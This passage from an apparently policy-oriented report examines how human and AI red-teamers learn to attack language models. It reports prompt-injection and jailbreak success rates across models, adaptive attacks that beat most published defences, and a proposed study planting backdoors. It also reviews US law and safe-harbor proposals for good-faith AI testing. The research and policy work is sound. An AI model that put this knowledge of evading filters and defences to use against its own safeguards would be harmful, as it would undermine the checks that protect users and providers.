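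DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a better substitute in one respect, because it completed about as many ordinary tasks as the commercial models. However, user attacks worked on it twice as often as on GPT-5.5 in the same software, so students who practised only on DeepSeek might overestimate how well an attack would work on a commercial agent.

Attack success also depends on the software around the model. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's agent software to OpenClaw cut the success rate of user attacks from 58.8% to 38.6%. Teachers who want students to learn transferable skills may need to vary the agent software as well as the model.

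Chen and colleagues tuned every attack on a commercial model, GPT-5.1, and measured how well the attacks carried over to other models. They did not test transfer in the opposite direction, which matters for students who practise on an open-weight model such as GPT-OSS-120B and then test a commercial agent. Those students' success rate could be quite different.

### How the practice model affects an AI attacker

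In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the choice of practice model affects later success, though the learner was an AI. They trained a small open-weight model to write prompt injections by trial and error, rewarding it when an attack worked. The untrained attacker never succeeded against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, so it received no rewards to learn from. The researchers then let it practise on other models before attacking these two.

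| Practice models, in order | Final target | Test cases where at least one of ten attacks worked |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, Luna | Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna | Luna | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, Terra | Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 45.0% |

Both GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano were weak enough for the attacker to beat, but only practice on GPT-5 nano prepared it for Luna. The training method compares several attacks on the same task, and the attacker learns only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails. If each of K independent attacks succeeds with probability s, the chance of getting both outcomes is 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K. For ten attacks, this is about 89% when s is 20%, but only 1% when s is 0.1%. An attacker that starts each stage with almost no successes therefore improves very slowly, if at all.

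People can learn from a failed attack by studying the refusal, so students may cope better with a difficult target. Still, the experiment suggests that a teacher should choose models that students can sometimes beat, and check that success on one helps them with the next. Every model in the successful sequence came from OpenAI. If OpenAI retired GPT-5 nano, other researchers would have to find another model to start with.

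The attacker's skill partly carried over to other models. After practising on Terra, it succeeded against six models it had never attacked, including in 47.3% of test cases on GPT-6 Luna. On Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, it succeeded in 35.5% of cases, and practising on that model more than doubled its success rate to 82.3%.

### Reused attacks and attackers who adapt

A student can also learn attacks from a published list without learning how to change one that fails. Nasr and colleagues compared reused attacks with adaptive ones, which the attacker keeps changing in response to the defence. They tested 12 published defences, including filters, special instructions and extra safety training. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks worked, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

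In a fixed benchmark, 2% of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, let through 71% of these attacks.

The difference between reused and adaptive attacks also appeared on models with no added defence:

| Model | Reused attack | Adaptive automated attack |
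|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (open-weight) | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |

The reused attack worked about a third of the time on Llama and never worked on GPT-5 Mini. A student who tried only that attack might conclude that GPT-5 Mini was safe, but the adaptive attacker broke it in three quarters of cases. This suggests that the ability to revise an attack carries over between models better than any particular attack does.

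Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. At least one person succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the automated attacker succeeded on 69% of them. With one defence on GPT-5 Mini, though, only two or three submissions in a thousand worked.

Three people attempted all 29 combinations, and two of them did worse than the automated attacker. The best succeeded on 75%, missing about a quarter of the weaknesses that others found, which supports using testers who don't all make the same mistakes. The comparison between people and software is rough, because people chose how much effort to spend on each task and hundreds of people together had many more chances to succeed.

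Knowing how a defence works can help too. The automated attacker succeeded against a defence called MELON 76% of the time without information about its design, and 95% of the time with that information. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend giving human testers full details of the defences. Commercial providers rarely give students this information, though a class can get it by installing a published defence on a downloaded model.

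Lists of known attacks are still useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the automated attacker's successes, so a student who knows the existing strategies has plenty to work with. Lists also help testers check whether an old flaw has returned. But a course that grades students on how many listed attacks they can run would reward the approach that failed most often in these experiments. A better exercise would give students a defence that blocks every attack on the list and ask them to work out why, then adapt their attacks.

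Adapting an attack takes more queries, which matters to students who pay for each one or have a low rate limit. The automated attacker could use up to 800 queries per task. Its successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. A class could afford that on most small models, but a student trying many tasks on an expensive model might not be able to.

### The missing training experiment

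None of these experiments trained people on different models and then compared the flaws they found. The competitions involved people, but participants had different experience and chose their own targets. Yin and colleagues controlled the training, but their learner was an AI. Littlewood and colleagues trained students in different methods, but on ordinary software.

A direct test would randomly assign beginners to four courses with the same teacher, hours and exercises:

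| Course | Practice models | What students can see |
|---|---|---|
| One company | One provider's commercial models | Answers only |
| Several companies | Three providers' commercial models | Answers only |
| Open-weight, closed view | Several downloaded models | Answers only |
| Open-weight, full view | The same downloaded models | Answers, activations and weights |

Comparing the two commercial courses would show whether training on models from several companies helps. Students in the two open-weight courses would use the same models, so comparing those courses would show whether practice with a model's internals helps. If the commercial and open-weight models were about equally capable, comparing the several-company course with the closed-view course would show how well open-weight models substitute for commercial ones.

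All the students would then test the same unfamiliar systems. The organisers would plant about 20 flaws so that they knew which ones the students missed. They could train a backdoor or a bias against one dialect into a new open-weight model, and build an email assistant that leaks information on a commercial one. Students would test the systems first through an API, and then with access to the open-weight model's internals. This would separate the effects of their training from the effects of their access. Human graders who didn't know which course each student had taken would judge the reports, because an automated grader could miss the same flaws as the students.

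The study would need about 144 students, 36 in each of four courses, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two courses at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the share of flaws found has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points among students in the same course, which gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/10)² ≈ 36 students per course. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many.

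The organisers should also measure shared blind spots. For each flaw, they could compare how often two students from the same course both miss it with how often two students from different courses do. If students missed a flaw only because it was hard for everyone, the two rates would be about the same. If students from the same course missed the same flaws more often, their training would be a likely cause.

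Even a good version of this study would cover only weeks of practice, while professionals may work with the same models for years. The organisers would also need the providers' permission and model versions that stayed fixed and available until the last student finished.

Gray Swan may already have data for a cheaper test. Its competition website disguised the model names and started each participant on an effectively random model. With 464 participants and 13 models, about 36 people would have started on each. If Gray Swan recorded these assignments, researchers could check whether people who started on Qwen later broke different models, or found different kinds of attack, from those who started on Claude. Participants could switch models at any time, so the starting model may have had little influence on what they learned.

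## Proposals and laws to protect good-faith testing

A researcher who attacks a commercial model without permission can lose the account, face a legal claim, or both. These risks need different remedies, because a provider that promises not to sue can still close the account, and a law that protects researchers from prosecution doesn't require any company to give them access.

### Contract, computer crime and copyright

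In the United States, three areas of law could apply to a jailbreak.

| Law | What the tester might have done | Who can act | What would remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Broken the provider's terms | The provider | The provider's permission |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Used a computer without authorization, or gone beyond it | The provider, by suing, or prosecutors | The provider's authorization |
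| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Got around a technical lock on a copyrighted work | The provider, by suing, or prosecutors if the tester acted wilfully and for profit | An official exemption, or the copyright owner's permission |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Longpre and colleagues warn that an AI developer could use it to sue someone who accesses a model in a way the developer didn't intend, although they acknowledge that applying it to attacks on AI models is complicated. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information on a computer don't break this law by obtaining it for an improper purpose. The ruling helps testers with valid accounts, but the court left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical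 barrier can.

Congress wrote Section 1201 with things like DVD encryption in mind. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities from it on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to promote security or safety.

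This policy restrains only federal prosecutors. Companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also covers some AI flaws more clearly than others. A prompt injection that leaks a password is clearly a security flaw, but a chatbot's worse answers to speakers of one dialect may not be. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, says the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". In late 2025, HackerOne (2025) asked the White House's science office to lead work on clear protections, and noted that no action had yet extended such protections to research on AI trustworthiness and accountability in general.

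### The request for a copyright exemption

The most detailed official examination of these questions began when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption from section 1201 for people who research bias in generative AI models. Others then tried to widen the proposed exemption. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memo about a meeting with copyright officials, supports protecting research on trustworthiness generally, "not limited to security or safety". Longpre and his co-author Kevin Klyman attended the meeting for a group of academics. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support, and Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* quotes him calling the research "essential to ensuring public safety and equity".

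Supporters argued that an existing exemption for security research might not cover tests for discrimination or other harmful output. They said researchers feared being suspended or sued. They also argued that the research was fair use, because it copies little and produces information about a model rather than a product that competes with it.

The opponents were an association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group of copyright owners. They thought the exemption was so broad that it could cover any television or disc player with AI in it. They also complained that supporters hadn't identified which technical locks blocked them. In their view, the real obstacle was the providers' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot waive.

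The Register largely agreed with the opponents on this last point. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), she called the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 probably didn't prohibit the research. She considered three barriers that supporters had described.

| Barrier | How testers get around it | The Register's view |
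|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bans | Open another account | Using a valid login isn't circumvention, even if it breaks the terms. Hacking the login system could be. |
| Rate limits | Wait between requests, or switch internet addresses | The limit doesn't control access to a work. Waiting is closer to obeying the rule than evading it. |
| Filters and safety training | Write jailbreak prompts, or fine-tune the model | Nobody needs a key to get past these, since countless ordinary prompts get through. The system seems to process a jailbreak like any other prompt. |

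The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but supported an exemption. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt the model was trained not to reveal would count as circumvention, but the Register disagreed. Their disagreement doesn't affect the email exercise described earlier, because the students write the system prompt themselves, but it could matter to someone who tries to extract a commercial chatbot's hidden instructions.

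The other difficulty was showing that section 1201 had hindered research. Supporters cited Midjourney's bans of the artist Reid Southen and *Masterkey*, which cut back its tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. The Register accepted both as some evidence that account controls had hindered research, but saw no sign that anyone had stopped because of section 1201. Southen had responded to the bans by opening more accounts. The Register also noted that Longpre and colleagues had cited nothing to support their estimate that repeated suspensions cost hundreds of dollars.

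She wanted at least one concrete example of a project that the law had deterred, even if it involved no lawsuit or threatening letter. Such examples are hard to find because people rarely write about research they decided not to do. But supporters included many active researchers, who might have been expected to know of one.

The Register thought an exemption might backfire by implying that any research outside it was illegal. She also had reservations about letting people circumvent controls on servers they had no right to use, partly because running a large model costs its owner money.

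The Librarian of Congress followed her advice in a final rule on 25 October 2024, as Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201* reports. The Hacking Policy Council was on the losing side, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the council was pleased that officials had confirmed that these research techniques don't violate section 1201, as it had repeatedly asked them to do.

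That confirmation is useful but limited, because the Register wrote only that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply, on what she called a thin record, and a court could disagree. Her reasoning also suggests that copyright law was never the main obstacle. She found that the companies' control of their own platforms inhibits this research, so an exemption would not have restored Southen's accounts.

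Supporters can try again in the current round of exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of 7 December for evidence in favour of new exemptions and 22 February 2027 for opposition, and any new exemption would start in October 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. That should preserve the exemption for security research, whose renewal Blaze and Bellovin requested in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. But that exemption requires testers to have lawfully acquired the device or to have its operator's permission, so it offers little protection to someone who jailbreaks a provider's model without asking.

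### What Longpre and colleagues want providers to promise

Only a provider can waive its terms or keep an account open, so in 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit voluntarily to a legal safe harbor and a technical one.

| Commitment | What it would mean for a tester |
|---|---|
| **Legal:** no legal action against good-faith researchers who follow the disclosure policy | The company won't sue, or threaten to. |
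| **Legal:** no claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Any doubt about section 1201 stops mattering, at least with this company. |
| **Legal:** research counts as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws | The company has given the permission that the hacking laws require. |
| **Legal:** a waiver of conflicting terms, for the research only | A jailbreak test doesn't break the contract. |
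| **Legal:** support if somebody else sues | The company will make it known that the research was in good faith. |
| **Technical:** "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts | The account should survive the test. |
| **Technical:** no limits on research because it is against the company's interests | An embarrassing finding isn't grounds for a ban. |
| **Technical:** independent, transparent and timely review of research proposals | Someone outside the company helps decide who gets access. |
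| **Technical:** a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement after mistakes | A banned researcher can get the account back. |

In return, researchers would accept duties that are common in computer security. They would test only the systems the company has listed and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law. They could not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across such data by accident, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

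The protection would cover every kind of output that the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and false medical advice as well as security flaws. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition to be that the company is not the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic were the only judges under the policies that Longpre and colleagues examined.

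Protecting good-faith testing still requires someone to distinguish researchers from criminals. Longpre and colleagues suggest that providers delegate this to universities, nonprofits or public bodies such as the NAIRR program. Each organisation would get its own API keys, decide which of its researchers could use them, and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has given researchers access to its social media data in a similar way, through the University of Michigan. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that delegation would achieve little if companies chose only a few partners or excluded their critics. For companies unwilling to delegate the decision, they propose an appeals process with published criteria and results and, ideally, independent reviewers.

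Some of these promises are weaker than they appear. A provider can make "all reasonable efforts" and still ban a researcher by mistake. The promise of reinstatement helps only if the appeal is quick, since a student with a thesis due in May gains little from winning an appeal in June.

### Reporting a flaw that affects several companies

Longpre and a larger group of colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which covers what happens after someone finds a flaw. They propose a standard report form, shared rules for researchers, and better ways to pass each report on to everyone the flaw might affect. They also want providers to run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for the people who report them.

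The last proposal, a shared reporting channel, matters because attacks often work on more than one model. A student who finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots now has to study three sets of rules and send three reports, and one company may welcome a report that another treats as an admission of breaking its rules. The channel would also help the many businesses that build products on those models, which may otherwise never hear of the flaw. But it would have to be very secure, because a collection of unpatched jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals.

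### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) released the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, to grant "limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service", and to support researchers if a third party pursues them. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

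The framework covers more than security. HackerOne's guide for companies lists "probing model behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses, or robustness issues", so a test of whether a chatbot gives biased answers could qualify, even though it might fall outside the Justice Department's policy.

HackerOne also says in its guide that if a company and a researcher disagree about whether work was done in good faith, they should look to common practice in security research, and the company can't decide alone. The company also can't later withdraw protection for work that already qualified. But the guide doesn't name anyone to settle disputes, so they could remain unresolved.

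HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version, which then appears as a badge on their program pages. The badge doesn't change which systems are open to testing, so if a company has listed its website but not its chatbot, the chatbot remains off limits. A company whose bounty excludes jailbreaks, as Anthropic's main one does, would also need to explain whether the badge overrides that exclusion.

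HackerOne doesn't seem to have published a list of AI providers that have adopted its framework. Its announcement names Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter. OpenAI runs its main bounty through a competing platform, Bugcrowd. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to CyberScoop's request for comment when the framework came out.

CyberScoop also describes a condition in Anthropic's disclosure policy that allows researchers to take only the steps "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. Security rules like this can suit AI research poorly. The limit makes sense for a database, where one successful entry proves the flaw exists and every further one exposes somebody's data. But a model's flaws are often a matter of how frequently it fails. Testers who stopped at the first leak could easily have missed, for example, that one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked a secret key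 more than three times as often as another.

### What laws and codes require

HackerOne's framework and the proposals of Longpre and colleagues depend on companies volunteering. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for companies that sign it. Signing is optional, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

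For models that could pose systemic risks, the Code commits signatories to giving "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access after release. This includes the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must follow rules much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed, and the company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

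That combines a legal and a technical safe harbor in one document. But the company chooses the evaluators by criteria it publishes, and the Code doesn't define an adequate number of them. The Code also focuses on systemic risks such as help with biological weapons, so a researcher who studies ordinary bias or false legal advice may not qualify.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers and gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require companies to give outside testers access to their models, and its whistleblower protection wouldn't help an independent tester who loses an account.

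Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026), describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Government testing could find flaws that outsiders miss, but it wouldn't by itself give university researchers accounts or protect them from lawsuits.

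### Would safe harbors help criminals?

Longpre and colleagues argue that claiming to be a researcher wouldn't be enough to protect someone caught writing malware with a chatbot. Their proposed safe harbor depends on what people did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak, or never reported it, would lose the protection. Longpre and colleagues also cite an earlier argument about social media research that such a safe harbor wouldn't enable more malicious use than already occurs.

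That answer works well for lawsuits, which are brought after the conduct in question. It works less well for accounts, because the provider has to decide whether to keep one open before anyone knows how the user will behave. If an account stays open during a week-long review, the user could cause harm throughout that time.

Judging intent is also hard when researchers are rare. Suppose a provider suspends 1,000 accounts for jailbreaking, 50 of them belonging to researchers, and everyone appeals, claiming to be a researcher. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the researchers and wrongly believe only 5% of the rest, they would restore 45 researchers' accounts and about 48 others, so more than half of the restored accounts would belong to people who had lied. Checking researchers before they start avoids much of this, since a university knows who its students are. But it leaves out self-taught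 testers, who would have to rely on appeals.

Providers may also worry about being blamed for what a protected user does. Under the proposal, companies would keep all their existing duties to prevent misuse, and universities would be responsible for how their keys are used. Some universities may not want that responsibility. Lavinda couldn't get a clear answer from one university even about a free workspace for scientists, which carried far less risk than a licence to jailbreak.

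A company also can't exempt testers from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues note that generating certain images is illegal in some places even as part of a test, and they want governments to issue guidance or pass laws for such cases. Until then, a safe harbor may work best for the least risky tests.

The hardest objection is that publishing a jailbreak after a fixed wait can be dangerous. A 90-day wait suits ordinary software because a company can usually release a fix in that time. A jailbreak may still work after 90 days, and one that gets a model to give instructions for making a pathogen shouldn't become public just because a deadline has passed. Longpre and colleagues allow disclosure policies to set stricter rules for the most dangerous exploits. Researchers can also publish how often an attack worked without printing the prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office found that several of the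 studies it examined already limited the risk by shortening harmful answers or showing only a few examples. With these limits, other testers learn that a flaw exists but can't practise the attack.

### Three cases and a classroom

The table shows how the main protections would apply to three problems testers have faced, if the provider had adopted each protection and the tester had followed the rules.

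| Protection | Suspended account | Request blocked by a classifier | Model withdrawn by government order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbor | No help. The provider can still close the account. | The tester can try to get around the block without fear of a lawsuit. | No help |
| Technical safe harbor | The tester can appeal and should get the account back. | Repeated blocks shouldn't cost the tester the account, but the classifier can stay on. | No help |
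| HackerOne's framework | Uncertain. It relaxes some terms but doesn't mention suspensions. | Same as the legal safe harbor, if the model is open to testing | No help |
| EU Code of Practice | Protects the evaluators the company has chosen | Chosen evaluators can use a version with fewer safeguards. | No help |
| Copyright exemption | No help | Little help, since section 1201 probably doesn't apply | No help |

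Midjourney's bans of Southen are the clearest case for a technical safe harbor. It would have required Midjourney to explain the bans and hear an appeal, and Midjourney couldn't have justified them by saying that his findings hurt the company. The legal safe harbor would have addressed the threat of legal action that Midjourney added to its terms.

Longpre and colleagues wrote their technical safe harbor for research into the provider's own systems, so it wouldn't protect the people whom OpenAI reportedly banned for reverse engineering televisions. Those users were studying Samsung's software and using OpenAI's model as a tool. They could still benefit from the proposal's appeals process, which would be open to anyone whose account was restricted over alleged misuse.

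A request blocked by a classifier is a useful result for someone testing the whole product, but someone studying how the model itself refuses needs the classifier turned off. Promises about lawsuits or accounts do not provide that access, and among these protections only the EU Code deals with it.

No company could have guaranteed researchers access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because the government ordered its withdrawal. Vetting by universities might have reduced the disruption. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, but a university could have confirmed which of its researchers were US citizens. The government would still have had to accept that arrangement, and foreign students would have lost access anyway.

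Classroom exercises fit awkwardly into all of these schemes. Under the Justice Department's definition, good-faith research produces information used mainly to promote security or safety. Students who repeat a well-known jailbreak learn something, but they may have nothing new to report. A lecturer could argue that training future testers promotes safety, and a sympathetic company might agree. The argument is easier to make if the students are looking for new flaws and the lecturer collects and reports what they find.

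The EU Code wouldn't cover the class unless a provider accepted it as an evaluator, which seems unlikely. HackerOne's framework might cover it if the provider had adopted the framework and opened the model to testing, because its guide doesn't limit protection to professionals. The university keys that Longpre and colleagues propose would suit teaching best. A lecturer could ask their own institution for permission, and students could practise on a current commercial model without risking the accounts they use for other work.
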